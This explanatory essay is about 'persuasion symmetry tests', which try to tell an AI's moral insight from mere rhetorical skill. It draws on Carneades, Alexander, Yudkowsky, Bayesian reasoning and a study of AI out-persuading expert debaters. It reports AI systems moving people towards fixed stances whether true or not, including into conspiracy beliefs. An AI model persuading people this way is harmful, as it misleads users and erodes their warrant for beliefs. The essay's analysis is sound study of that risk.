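# Persuasion symmetry tests: telling moral insight from rhetorical skill in AI arguments

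## The problem and the idea of the test

Conversational AI systems can change people's moral opinions, but most moral questions have no agreed answer against which to check the new opinion. Suppose a woman who has always eaten meat discusses it with a chatbot for fifteen minutes. The chatbot describes conditions on pig farms, replies to each of her objections, and convinces her that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong. She cannot look up whether that is true, as she could if they had discussed the boiling point of ethanol.

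The system may have pointed out a good reason that she had overlooked. Or it may be so good at arguing that it would have convinced her just as easily that buying such meat is fine, if someone had asked it to. The two cases look alike to her, since in both she hears strong arguments and runs out of replies.

Moral insight is a correct grasp of what is right or wrong, or of the reasons for it. Rhetorical skill is the ability to make people accept a conclusion whether or not it is true. A persuader can have both, or one without the other. On factual questions, a researcher can separate insight from rhetorical skill by counting how often the persuader leads people towards the ground truth, an answer known independently of the argument. Moral questions rarely allow this, so any check has to be indirect.

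A persuasion symmetry test is one such check, comparing how far the same persuader shifts the views of similar people when it argues for a claim and when it argues for the opposite. The term is a description, not the name of an established protocol. In the simplest version, the chatbot tries to convince one group that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong and a second group that it is acceptable. The groups have to be separate because anyone who had both conversations would start the second already influenced by the first.

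Suppose the chatbot moves the first group 12 points towards "wrong" on a 100-point scale and the second group 12 points towards "acceptable". The woman could then have ended up on either side, depending on the chatbot's instructions, so her change of mind is poor evidence about which side is right. The next section explains why in terms of probability. If the figures are instead 12 and 4, something favours the first side. It may be a truth advantage, meaning the extra persuasive effect that a position has because it is true, with the persuader's skill and effort held equal. It may also have another cause, such as a public that already leaned that way.

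An even result would affect how much weight the woman should give to having been persuaded, though she could still examine the arguments themselves. It would not show that the conclusion is false or that the chatbot has no moral insight. A good barrister can understand exactly why a client is guilty and still defend him well.

### Carneades in Rome

The worry about a speaker who can argue either side of a moral question is much older than AI. In 155 BC Athens sent three philosophers to Rome to ask for relief from a fine of about 500 talents for sacking the town of Oropus. One of them was Carneades, head of the Academy, Plato's school, which had since turned to scepticism. According to the tradition described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004), he lectured in defence of justice one day and against it the next, rebutting his own arguments.

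Little remains of the first speech. In *The Divine Institutes*, written more than four centuries later, the Christian writer Lactantius says only that Carneades gathered all the arguments for justice so that he could overthrow them. Lactantius summarises the second speech more fully. In this account, Carneades argued that people make laws for their own advantage, and that the laws change with the people and the times, so there is no natural law. All animals, including humans, seek their own good. Justice therefore either does not exist or is the greatest folly, because the just person harms himself to benefit others. If the Romans wished to be just, they would have to give back what they had conquered and return to living in cottages.

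Carneades then turned to particular cases. A man is selling a house that only he knows to be infected. He would be good but foolish to tell the buyer, since he would get a low price or none, and wise but wicked to keep quiet. In another case, a shipwrecked man sees someone weaker clinging to a plank that could save his own life, with no witnesses around. Pushing the other man off would be wise but unjust, while he would drown if he acted justly and held back. In each case the wise act and the just act are different, so the listener has to give up either wisdom or justice. Lactantius, who did not want the argument to succeed, called it subtle and acute and thought that Cicero had been unable to refute it.

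According to Pliny's *Natural History* (1952 translation), Cato the Elder, the former censor, advised sending the envoys away as soon as possible because it was hard to tell where the truth lay when Carneades was speaking. In Plutarch's *Marcus Cato* (1914 translation), he complains to the Senate that the envoys were persuasive enough to obtain anything they wished, and urges a quick vote so that they can go back to lecturing the sons of Greece. Plutarch adds that Cato acted from a general aversion to philosophy and bore Carneades no personal grudge. Pliny's version is more interesting here because the complaint is about evidence. Cato objects that such a powerful speaker makes it harder for the audience to work out what is true, but he does not accuse Carneades of lying.

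How much of this happened is uncertain. Carneades wrote nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the ancient accounts of the two lectures were all written much later, and that scholars have doubted every part of the story, including whether he gave the lectures at all. Quintilian repeats the story as hearsay in *Institutio Oratoria* (1920 translation) and adds that Carneades was not himself an unjust man. Plutarch describes the embassy but doesn't mention a pair of speeches on justice. Lactantius seems to have relied on Cicero's *Republic*, a dialogue in which the character Philus argues against justice, and historians disagree about how much of that argument came from Carneades. In *Scepticism at the Birth of Satire*, Goh (2018) reports the classicist J. G. F. Powell's view that nobody can verify the lectures and that Cicero made them up. Goh accepts that this is possible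 but finds it plausible that the tradition arose soon after the visit.

There is better evidence for the embassy itself. In *Noctes Atticae*, Aulus Gellius cites the historian Polybius, who was alive at the time, as saying that all three envoys were admired as orators. There is also early evidence of Carneades' reputation. The satirist Lucilius, who died within thirty years of Carneades' death, has the god Neptune say that a problem could not be solved even if the underworld sent Carneades back.

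Even if the accounts of the two lectures are accurate, the lectures would make a poor experiment. The same people heard both, and the speech against justice had the advantage of coming second and answering the first. No source records how many listeners changed their minds on either day. The Academy also had a respectable reason for arguing this way. Many ancient reports describe arguing both sides of a question as its method for discovering the truth. A Roman who attended both days could compare the two cases and judge for himself, but one who attended only one day went home with a conclusion and no idea how strong the opposite case could be made to sound. A person talking with an AI system that argues for one side is in the same position as a Roman who heard only one lecture.

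### Does truth have an edge?

If Carneades really was equally convincing on both days, Aristotle's influential view of persuasion needs some defending. In *Rhetoric* (1355a), he held that people have a sufficient natural instinct for what is true and usually arrive at it. He thought rhetoric was useful because true and just things "have a natural tendency to prevail over their opposites", so when judges decide wrongly, the fault must lie with the speakers.

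This amounts to a claim that truth advantages exist, and it explicitly covers morality, since Aristotle includes what is just along with what is true. Because of his remark about the speakers, ordinary contests can hardly count against the claim. Whenever the worse cause wins, a defender of Aristotle can reply that it had the better advocate. A persuasion symmetry test removes that reply by giving both causes the same advocate.

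The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defended a narrower version of the idea in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it is stronger in the hands of people who are right. In ideal conditions, they can present better evidence, cite more experts and appeal to more compelling moral principles. Violence is a symmetric weapon because bad people can punch as hard as good people.

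Unlike Aristotle, Alexander groups rhetoric with violence. Martin Luther King made moving emotional appeals for good ends and Hitler made them for terrible ones. Alexander makes the same point about documentaries. A health agency can film the smoker who died of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film the man whom tobacco-funded research saved. He concludes that a side that depends on such methods should expect to win about half the time, and then only "by coincidence".

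So it matters a good deal whether a conversation with a persuasive AI resembles logical debate or rhetoric. Alexander set minimum conditions for logical debate. Two people with opposing views choose to talk to each other, with mutual respect and no cheering audience, and they stick to the subject. Each hopes to convince the other and accepts that the other might convince them. A private chat with a polite, well-informed system meets several of these conditions, which may be part of why it feels like honest inquiry. But a system instructed to move someone towards a fixed conclusion fails the last condition. The chatbot will not adopt the woman's view and stop arguing, however good her objections are.

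Alexander also thought that the advantage of good arguments was small and slow to appear. He compared debate to psychotherapy, in which months of conversation gradually weaken a false belief, and said that no single moment had ever changed his own mind. If he is right, a test built on one short conversation could miss an advantage that shows only after many conversations.

LessWrong's glossary entry *Asymmetric Weapons* (2021) records a warning from the writer Davis Kingsley that a method can be asymmetric in favour of the wrong side. Alexander himself later asked, in a piece listed in audio form on Play Podcasts, whether the asymmetry of reason runs in the wrong direction on some issues. A false position might have arguments that are easy to state, while the true one rests on experience that is hard to put into words. An uneven result in a persuasion symmetry test therefore needs an explanation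 before anyone can treat it as a sign of truth.

### AI against expert human persuaders

For most of history, few speakers were as persuasive as Carneades is said to have been, and Cato could deal with the problem by sending one man home. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give reason to think that persuasion of this quality is now widely available. They ran four preregistered experiments, filing their plans before collecting data, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

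In the first three experiments, each participant rated a stance on a UK policy issue from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a persuader, and rated the stance again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a human persuader or one of several leading AI models, and did not tell them which. They measured each effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

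The researchers also tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues by vote, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three came back for coaching, where they could practise against the AI, study their own earlier transcripts and see what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

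| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row is measured against the AI's result in the same experiment, while the leads in the other rows come from estimates that pool all three experiments. No individual debater or layperson had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

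The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed with Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to get participants to donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's lead on policy attitudes to how much information it supplied and how quickly. Elite debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims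 accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable lasting effect on donations.

All of this measures rhetorical skill. Each persuader argued for a stance that the researchers had fixed in advance, and was scored on how far people moved towards that stance, whether or not it was wise. The debaters had picked stances they expected to argue persuasively, not necessarily correct ones. Accuracy seems to have made little difference even on matters of fact. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasive effect, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated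 to how much the partner had got wrong.

These experiments supply only one arm of a persuasion symmetry test. Still, the explanation Hackenburg and colleagues offer for the AI's lead gives some reason to expect symmetry. If people are moved by a large number of claims, a system that can produce three dozen for either side should do well on both. But they could not establish why the number matters. Listeners may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, which would help a false position as much as a true one. Or a longer list may make each listener more likely to meet the argument she is most receptive to, which would leave room for a truth advantage if people are more receptive to good arguments than to bad ones. On factual questions, at least, AI can persuade people of either side. Other experiments they cite show it talking people into conspiracy beliefs as well as out of them.

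## What being persuaded is worth as evidence

Being persuaded can count as evidence in the same way as a positive medical test. A positive result is informative if ill people get one more often than healthy people. If everybody got one, a patient would learn nothing from hers. The woman whose chatbot convinced her that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong can similarly ask how likely it was to convince her if the claim is true, and how likely if it is false.

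### The calculation

A person's prior is the probability she gives a claim before hearing the argument, and her posterior is the probability she should give it afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects the two most simply in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and a probability of 10% is odds of 1/9. The rule is:

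posterior odds = prior odds × P(persuaded if true) / P(persuaded if false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the woman starts out undecided, and the chatbot would persuade her 70% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 70/60, or about 1.17, so her odds should rise from 1 to 1.17 and her probability from 50% to 54%. The conversation justifies a move of only four points, even if she feels that it settled the matter. If the chatbot would persuade her only 20% of the time when the claim was false, the ratio would be 3.5 and her probability should rise to 78%.

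| Persuaded if true | Persuaded if false | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 50% prior | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 60% | 1.17 | 54% | 11.5% |
| 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 78% | 28% |

The chatbot is equally convincing on true claims in every row. The rows differ in how often it persuades people of false ones, which the woman can't observe in a single conversation. The last column also shows how much her conclusion should depend on how likely she thought the claim was beforehand. Someone who thought it very unlikely should still think it probably false after being persuaded by an informative argument.

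Staying unpersuaded is also evidence about whether a claim is true. If a chatbot persuades listeners 70% of the time when a claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, it fails 30% and 80% of the time, respectively. A listener who starts out 50% confident in the claim and remains unpersuaded should therefore lower that confidence to about 27%.

A persuader can also become less informative as it becomes more persuasive. Suppose an ordinary speaker convinces people of 35% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The ratio is 3.5. A far more skilful speaker who convinces them of 90% and 80% has a ratio of about 1.13. Neither rate can exceed 100%, so a speaker who nearly always succeeds must have a ratio close to 1. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in the journal Philosophy & Technology, similarly warns that if AI becomes far more persuasive than humans without becoming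 reliably truthful, people across society will lose much of their warrant for beliefs formed through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat, which gives people a reason to stop relying on the argument but no reason to believe the opposite conclusion.

For disputed moral claims, nobody can measure how often a chatbot persuades people of the true side and how often it persuades them of the false side. A persuasion symmetry test measures its success rate on each side without establishing which is true. If both rates are 70%, the chatbot has convinced 70% of its listeners of a false conclusion, and the ratio of its success rate on the true side to its rate on the false side is 1 whichever side is true. If the rates are 70% and 20%, the ratio is 3.5 if the easier side to argue is true and about 0.29 if the harder side is, and the test alone can't show which ratio is correct.

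### Who picked the side

The calculation so far leaves out how the chatbot's side was chosen, which can matter more than anything it says. In the simplest case, a coin toss decides whether it argues that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong or that it is acceptable. The coin has no connection with the morality of farming, so the woman learns nothing from which side she hears, and only the likelihood ratio counts. If the chatbot persuades 70% of people whichever side it argues, she should end with the probability she started with.

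Many ordinary conversations with an AI are closer than they look to letting a coin toss decide which side it argues. *Sophistry on steroids?* (McKenna, 2025) compares persuasive AI to the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument for money, and points out that ChatGPT will argue on request that eating meat is wrong, unproblematic, or even right. When a user or a company picks the conclusion, the listener learns at most something about whoever picked it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* makes this point with a clever arguer who works for whichever of two box owners pays more. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that his client's box contains the diamond, and only then looks for reasons, so what he wrote is evidence of which owner bid more. If a curious inquirer examines the boxes first and then writes down a probability, the result is evidence about where the diamond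 is, even if the words on the page are the same.

Now suppose the AI chooses its own side, picks the true one 80% of the time, and persuades 70% of people whichever it picks. If the claim is true, the chance that the AI argues for it and succeeds is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. If the claim is false, the chance is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. The ratio of 4 raises a listener's probability for the claim from 50% to 80%, or from 10% to about 31%.

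All of that evidence comes from the chatbot's choice of side. The 70% chance of persuading the woman appears in both products and cancels out. She would have learned just as much by asking the chatbot which side it thought was right and stopping there. Even if she had heard the whole argument and found it unconvincing, she should still have changed her odds by a factor of 4, because the chatbot fails to persuade equally often on both sides. She is in effect relying on testimony, even if she feels that she worked through the reasons herself. The value of that testimony depends on the chatbot picking the right side 80% of the time, a figure that is very hard to check for moral questions.

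The side a model would choose may also be linked to how persuasively it argues. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* describes an experiment in which researchers measured language models' existing views on subjective questions and found that the models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. Such a model would be more persuasive on one side of a persuasion symmetry test even if truth had no effect on the audience. The result would show which side the model favoured, so the listener would again be relying on the model's judgment.

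The woman could also hear both cases and compare them. This can be informative even if each case, heard alone, persuades equally well. Two arguments can both win over most people who hear nothing else, even though one is better. The second case may mention facts that the first left out, or show that one of its central points has an easy answer. Suppose each case alone convinces 70% of its listeners, but two-thirds of the people who hear both choose the true side. Being convinced by either case alone then gives no evidence about which side is true, while the comparison has a ratio of 2 and takes an undecided person to 67% confidence in the side she chooses.

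The comparison can also fail. It doesn't help someone who always sides with the last speaker, and it requires equal effort on both cases. It also has to include the possible answers. A contest between "wrong" and "acceptable", for example, leaves out the view that buying meat is wrong only when the animals live badly.

### Arguers who select their evidence

Yudkowsky (2007) returned to the clever arguer in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, this time forbidding him to lie. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have, and then lists other genuine signs. If the listener raises her probability of a diamond with each sign, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make her believe anything. But she can't simply ignore true and relevant facts either.

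Yudkowsky answers that the listener should respond to the fact that this speaker, with his particular way of selecting what to say, chose to tell her this. In his example, a coin is equally likely to be biased two-to-one towards heads or two-to-one towards tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker decided which flips to report.

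If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing how they landed, each head doubles the odds that the coin is biased toward heads. The odds reach 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If he would have reported every head, the other seven flips must have been tails. Each tail halves the odds, leaving them at 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. If he wanted the listener to believe the coin was biased toward heads, and would have reported any three heads he could find, she learns only that there were at least three. That happens 99.7% of the time with a heads-biased coin and 70% of the time with a tails-biased one, so the odds are 1.42 to 1 and the probability is 59%.

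The third speaker is like a chatbot arguing for a conclusion under a truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate claims. The constraint guarantees that the flips reported as heads did land heads, but it still lets the speaker leave out the other seven flips.

Yudkowsky draws the same lesson from the Monty Hall problem. One of three doors hides $100,000. A contestant picks a door, and the host opens another to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty room, the contestant should switch. If he always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already found the money, switching loses it. The contestant sees the same thing each time and can't interpret it without knowing the host's habits. Users of a commercial chatbot are often in this position, since they may not know what instructions its operator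 gave it.

The arguments an arguer fails to produce can be as informative as the ones he gives. In a comment under his essay, Yudkowsky says that the probability a listener assigns to the clever arguer's conclusion should rise with each new point, then drop sharply when he says "Therefore", because she then knows that he has nothing more to offer. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, uses a statistical model to show that a weak argument can rationally lower a listener's belief in its conclusion if she expected the arguer to present his best material.

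This is a problem for listeners who are impressed by the number of claims. If a system could make 37 checkable claims for either side, about as many as AI made when it outdid the elite debaters, the woman should expect that many whether or not the conclusion is true. She should be more interested if it made only four, because she wouldn't expect so few.

Selected arguments still carry some information. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, the blogger dkl9 (2023) objects that making a convincing case is hard work, and that a clever arguer with ordinary resources often can't make one for a false claim. A convincing case is therefore weak evidence for the claim. This correction is fair, but it depends heavily on the arguer having only ordinary resources. A convincing argument is weaker evidence when it is easier to argue convincingly for a falsehood, as it is for a system that has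 vast knowledge and can work without rest.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

Scott Alexander turned this reasoning into a policy in his Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. A friend had complained that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments, meaning the ability to accept a conclusion once it has been proved to them, however unwelcome. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later decided that believing arguments this way would be a terrible idea.

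His reason was his experience with the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky. When he was young he read Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which were so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. The replies to the rebuttals made him feel silly for having doubted, and he changed his mind several more times as he read further. He stopped only after reading other cranks. They were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky and seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another, variously explaining the story of Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike.

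Alexander had in effect estimated his chance of being persuaded by something false. All four theories had seemed practically proven to him, but at least three had to be wrong, so he was about as likely to accept a false theory of ancient history as a true one. He concluded that in such a field, how convincing an argument is "provides no evidence either way", and that he should stick with his prior. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe and declines to argue about it.

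Alexander keeps the policy for infamously deceptive arguments in subjects he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. But he thinks most people should apply it much more widely. Almost any politician, con man or smooth-talking lover could outargue them, so they are right to refuse anything that sounds weird. People who have never been misled by a better arguer are in more danger. Alexander mentions a study which found that terrorists were disproportionately well-off and college-educated, with many engineers among them. He suggests that a clever engineer who has never met an argument too hard for him to judge may hear a persuasive case for terrorism and accept it.

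The policy is easier to follow in ancient history than in ethics. When Alexander stopped trusting his own assessments, he could turn to experts who had spent decades studying the evidence. The woman with the chatbot has no equally obvious authority to consult on whether buying bacon is wrong. Sticking with her prior means keeping whatever view she got from her upbringing and eating habits.

### Inspecting the argument

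A natural objection is that the woman knows what the chatbot told her, not only that it persuaded her. If it claimed that farms keep pregnant sows in crates too narrow to turn round in, she can look that up. She can also check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If she reasoned only from the fact that she changed her mind, she would be ignoring most of her evidence.

Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss anything unwelcome. Someone annoyed by an opposing argument usually knows her own side's best points already and has no reason to assume there are more, so he thinks the argument is still evidence for her. McKenna likewise finds it hard to see why changing one's mind in response to good arguments from an AI would be irrational, since that is just updating on new evidence. A commenter on LessWrong's page about *Epistemic learned helplessness*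 distinguishes understanding an argument from merely being unable to counter it, and thinks only the second leaves people open to manipulation.

The objection is partly right. If the woman confirms that the crates exist, she has learned something about farming that does not depend on how eloquent the chatbot was. But that fact doesn't settle the moral question by itself. She still has to judge how much a pig's suffering matters and whether cheap food could justify it, and she can't look up those answers. She has also checked only the facts that the chatbot chose to mention. As with the three heads, all of them could be true while the ones it left out supported the opposite conclusion.

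The people whose reactions supply the persuasion rates could also inspect the arguments. If inspecting them helped people reject false conclusions, the rate for false claims would be lower and the ratio higher. A measured ratio near 1 would mean that any inspecting they did hadn't helped. The woman can claim to do better only if she has reason to think she is better at finding flaws than they were, or if she checks things they had no time to check.

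In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl examines how much failing to find a flaw in an argument should count. Some misleading arguments appear flawless, because each step seems compelling and the reader can't find the mistake. There are such arguments even for absurd conclusions. Zeno's paradoxes appear to prove that nothing moves, and most people can't explain what is wrong with them, yet they still know that things move. According to what Fantl calls the Principle of Modesty, a clever opponent could easily produce an argument like this against many of the things we know. Meeting one therefore shouldn't surprise us much, and it gives us little reason to change our minds. Fantl thinks this holds for some controversial beliefs as well as for obvious ones.

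Fantl explains this with Bayes' theorem. The result depends on how often a misleading argument would look flawless to the particular reader. Suppose a man is 95% sure that it is wrong to punish an innocent person to deter crime, and he reads an argument for doing so and can find no flaw in it. If 90% of sound arguments on such subjects look flawless to him, and so do 60% of misleading ones, he should remain about 93% sure that this one is misleading. A specialist who was fooled by only 5% of misleading arguments, but was otherwise in the same position, should be only about 51% sure.

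So the amateur should be less shaken than the expert, and Fantl accepts this result, though it sounds odd. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne questions it in *Let Me Think About It More*. An amateur may feel that his original belief is obviously right, but he did not form that feeling from a representative sample of the evidence. If his inability to judge arguments is a reason to distrust the new one, it may also be a reason to distrust the ones that led him to his old view. Fantl's defence is meant only for people whose existing belief has strong support, and the woman's belief that eating meat is fine may never have had much.

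### Arguments nobody has told her yet

Ballantyne's work on evidence that people know about but haven't examined adds to the difficulty. He imagines someone who thought carefully about economic policy fifteen years ago, then got busy with work and family. A quick search now turns up hundreds of relevant articles and books, some of which must challenge her reasoning. Her old arguments still seem right to her, but Ballantyne thinks that in many such cases the belief is no longer rational, because the person can't assume that the unread material wouldn't undermine it.

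There are exceptions. She can discount the unread studies if a tobacco company funded them, and she can keep her belief if her present evidence is conclusive. Ballantyne thinks evidence on controversial questions in philosophy or economics is rarely conclusive. Fantl thinks knowledge can more often survive arguments that the believer can't answer, and this is their main disagreement.

The woman with the chatbot has very many arguments left to read, since the same system could write the opposite case in under a minute. That counts against her new belief, because she hasn't heard the replies, and against her old one, because an hour earlier she hadn't heard the case against factory farming. Discounting the chatbot's persuasiveness would return her to her prior, but Ballantyne's reasoning gives her grounds to hold that prior less firmly too. She may therefore end up less sure than before without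 having moved towards the chatbot's conclusion.

Hearing more arguments would help, but only if the supply is fair. McKenna describes a "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss public and moral questions. It includes arguments from friends, universities, think tanks and the media. Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and nobody can think of them all alone. The market works well if it offers a representative sample, which includes the central arguments for each position and weaker ones in proportion. McKenna mainly worries that a few companies with the resources to run large AI systems could flood the market and decide which arguments most people hear, even if the companies meant well and each argument was reasonable.

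When McKenna wrote, the available studies found AI roughly as persuasive as humans. Later experiments with elite debaters have superseded that assessment, but McKenna's worry doesn't depend on it, because it concerns the quantity of arguments and who controls them. The worry also limits how much hearing both sides can help, because a person who asks one AI system for the cases for and against still lets a single supplier decide what each side's best arguments are.

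### The policy applied to itself

Alexander's case for ignoring convincing arguments, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, is itself a convincing argument. If a reader should keep her prior beliefs whenever someone clever tries to change them, she should apparently also keep them when she reads this essay, and go on trusting arguments as before.

The policy avoids this contradiction because it doesn't cover all arguments. It applies only where a person has reason to think that false conclusions convince her about as often as true ones. She can find evidence of this in her own past, without relying on an eloquent essay, as Alexander did when he noticed that he had believed several theories that could not all be true. A persuasion symmetry test provides the same kind of evidence under better conditions, and the reader can count its results without being persuaded by anyone.

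The likelihood-ratio rule is also much easier to check than the average moral argument, since it takes a few lines of arithmetic and has no moral premises. The objection has some force against people who adopt the policy simply because they enjoyed the essay, since they were swayed by the same writing skill that the policy is meant to guard against.

### The slaveholder's excuse

A more serious objection is moral. Suppose a slaveholder in the 1840s hears an abolitionist speak and can't answer her. He reasons that clever people can make anything sound convincing, so he keeps his prior and continues to own slaves. The policy seems to excuse him. Worse, it would have protected almost every moral error that was once common, because people who grow up with an error have priors that favor it.

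On Fantl's view, a slaveholder who can't answer an argument against slavery isn't entitled to dismiss it, because only knowledge can survive an unanswerable argument and nobody can know something false. But this is little help to him in deciding what to do, since he would have claimed to know that slavery was permissible.

A better reply is that he has applied the policy to only one side. The defences of slavery he grew up with were also selected, largely by people who, like him, profited from it. If he discounts the abolitionist because she is a skilled arguer, he has at least as much reason to discount those defences, and his prior should have been much weaker. He could also have checked what she told him. Abolitionists published first-hand accounts by people who had escaped from slavery, and he could have asked the enslaved people who lived within walking distance.

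A likelihood ratio of 1 also doesn't justify carrying on as before. Suppose the slaveholder had always thought there was a 10% chance that the abolitionists were right. If the abolitionist's speech was worthless as evidence, the chance is still 10%, and a 10% chance of holding people captive unjustly is a strong reason to free them. The woman with the chatbot could reason similarly about bacon, which would be a much smaller sacrifice.

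This does not fully answer the objection. A slaveholder with a prior of one in a million would have remained comfortable, and a society in which everybody followed the policy would rarely reform itself through argument. Alexander comes close to conceding this at the end of his essay, where he says he is glad that some people never develop epistemic learned helplessness, even though they are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky. He thinks only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong, and make the possibility well enough known for others to consider it.

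The appeal to high stakes has its own weakness, because a skilled persuader can exaggerate the stakes too. Alexander mentions a man who accepted fundamentalist religion because of Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward justifies belief. If the woman changes her shopping because of a 10% chance of serious wrongdoing, she needs grounds for both the probability and the seriousness that don't depend on the chatbot's persuasiveness. The slaveholder could get such grounds by observing what was happening outside his own house.

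## When truth should win an argument, in theory

A speaker who chooses which coin flips to report can push a listener towards almost any conclusion without lying. One remedy is to add a second speaker who wants the opposite conclusion. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when this should give true claims an advantage, and the conditions are more demanding than they first look.

### Rivals who can hide facts but not forge them

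*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In the paper's model, the parties can withhold facts, but the listener can verify anything they provide.

Suppose a pig farm has had ten welfare inspections and failed four of them. The woman from the earlier examples wants to know how often it failed. A meat company's chatbot and an animal charity's chatbot both have all ten signed reports. Each can show her a report or withhold it, but neither can forge one. The company wants her to think the farm failed as few inspections as possible, and the charity wants her to think it failed as many as possible. So the company's chatbot shows her the six passes, the charity's shows her the four failures, and she ends up with the complete record.

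She doesn't have to be clever for this to work. The charity gains by showing her another failure if she believes there are too few, and the company gains by showing her another pass if she believes there are too many failures. More generally, according to the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, the listener learns the truth if, whatever it is, at least one party wants the listener to know it.

Adding speakers does not help unless their interests conflict. If the second chatbot belonged to a supermarket that sold the farm's pork, both chatbots would show her only the six passes. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough to inform an unsophisticated listener, but can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

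A sophisticated listener may not need the charity. If she knows that there were ten inspections and that the company would show her every pass, she can infer from six passes that the other four were failures. But she has to know a lot to reason this way. If she didn't know how many inspections there were, a farm that passed six out of six would look the same to her as one that passed six out of ten.

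All of this depends on her being able to verify the reports. If either side could easily forge them, she might receive two contradictory sets and believe the wrong one. The result also covers only what documents can establish, and they can't establish whether it is wrong to buy the farm's pork.

### The prosecutor who never lies

In the farm example, both sides already know the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) considers a persuader who controls which facts anyone learns.

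A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of error equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which tests to order and which witnesses to question, but he must report the result honestly.

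If he doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts 30%. He does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three-sevenths of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | 60 |
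| Clearing | 0 | 40 | 40 |

An incriminating result is 7/3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. The prior odds of guilt are 3/7, so the posterior odds are 3/7 × 7/3 = 1, or a probability of 50%. That is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people although only 30 are guilty. If the investigation incriminated even one more innocent person, an incriminated defendant would be more likely innocent than guilty, and she would acquit them all.

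The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and applies Bayes' theorem correctly, so nobody has tricked her. But she decides 70 out of 100 cases correctly, the same number she would get right by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence.

There is a truth advantage in this example, since the prosecutor wins every case against a guilty defendant and only 43% of cases against innocent ones. But half of his convictions are wrong, because he designed the investigation so that an incriminating result is just reliable enough to win. An AI system that chooses which studies to look for has some of the same control even if it reports them accurately, so a truth constraint would not remove that control.

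An opposing defence lawyer with the power to order further tests could overturn many of those 60 convictions, and the prosecutor could respond with more tests. In theory, two sides with completely opposed interests will end up revealing everything, provided some technical conditions hold. But economists have also built models in which competition makes the parties disclose less, so adding a rival does not always help.

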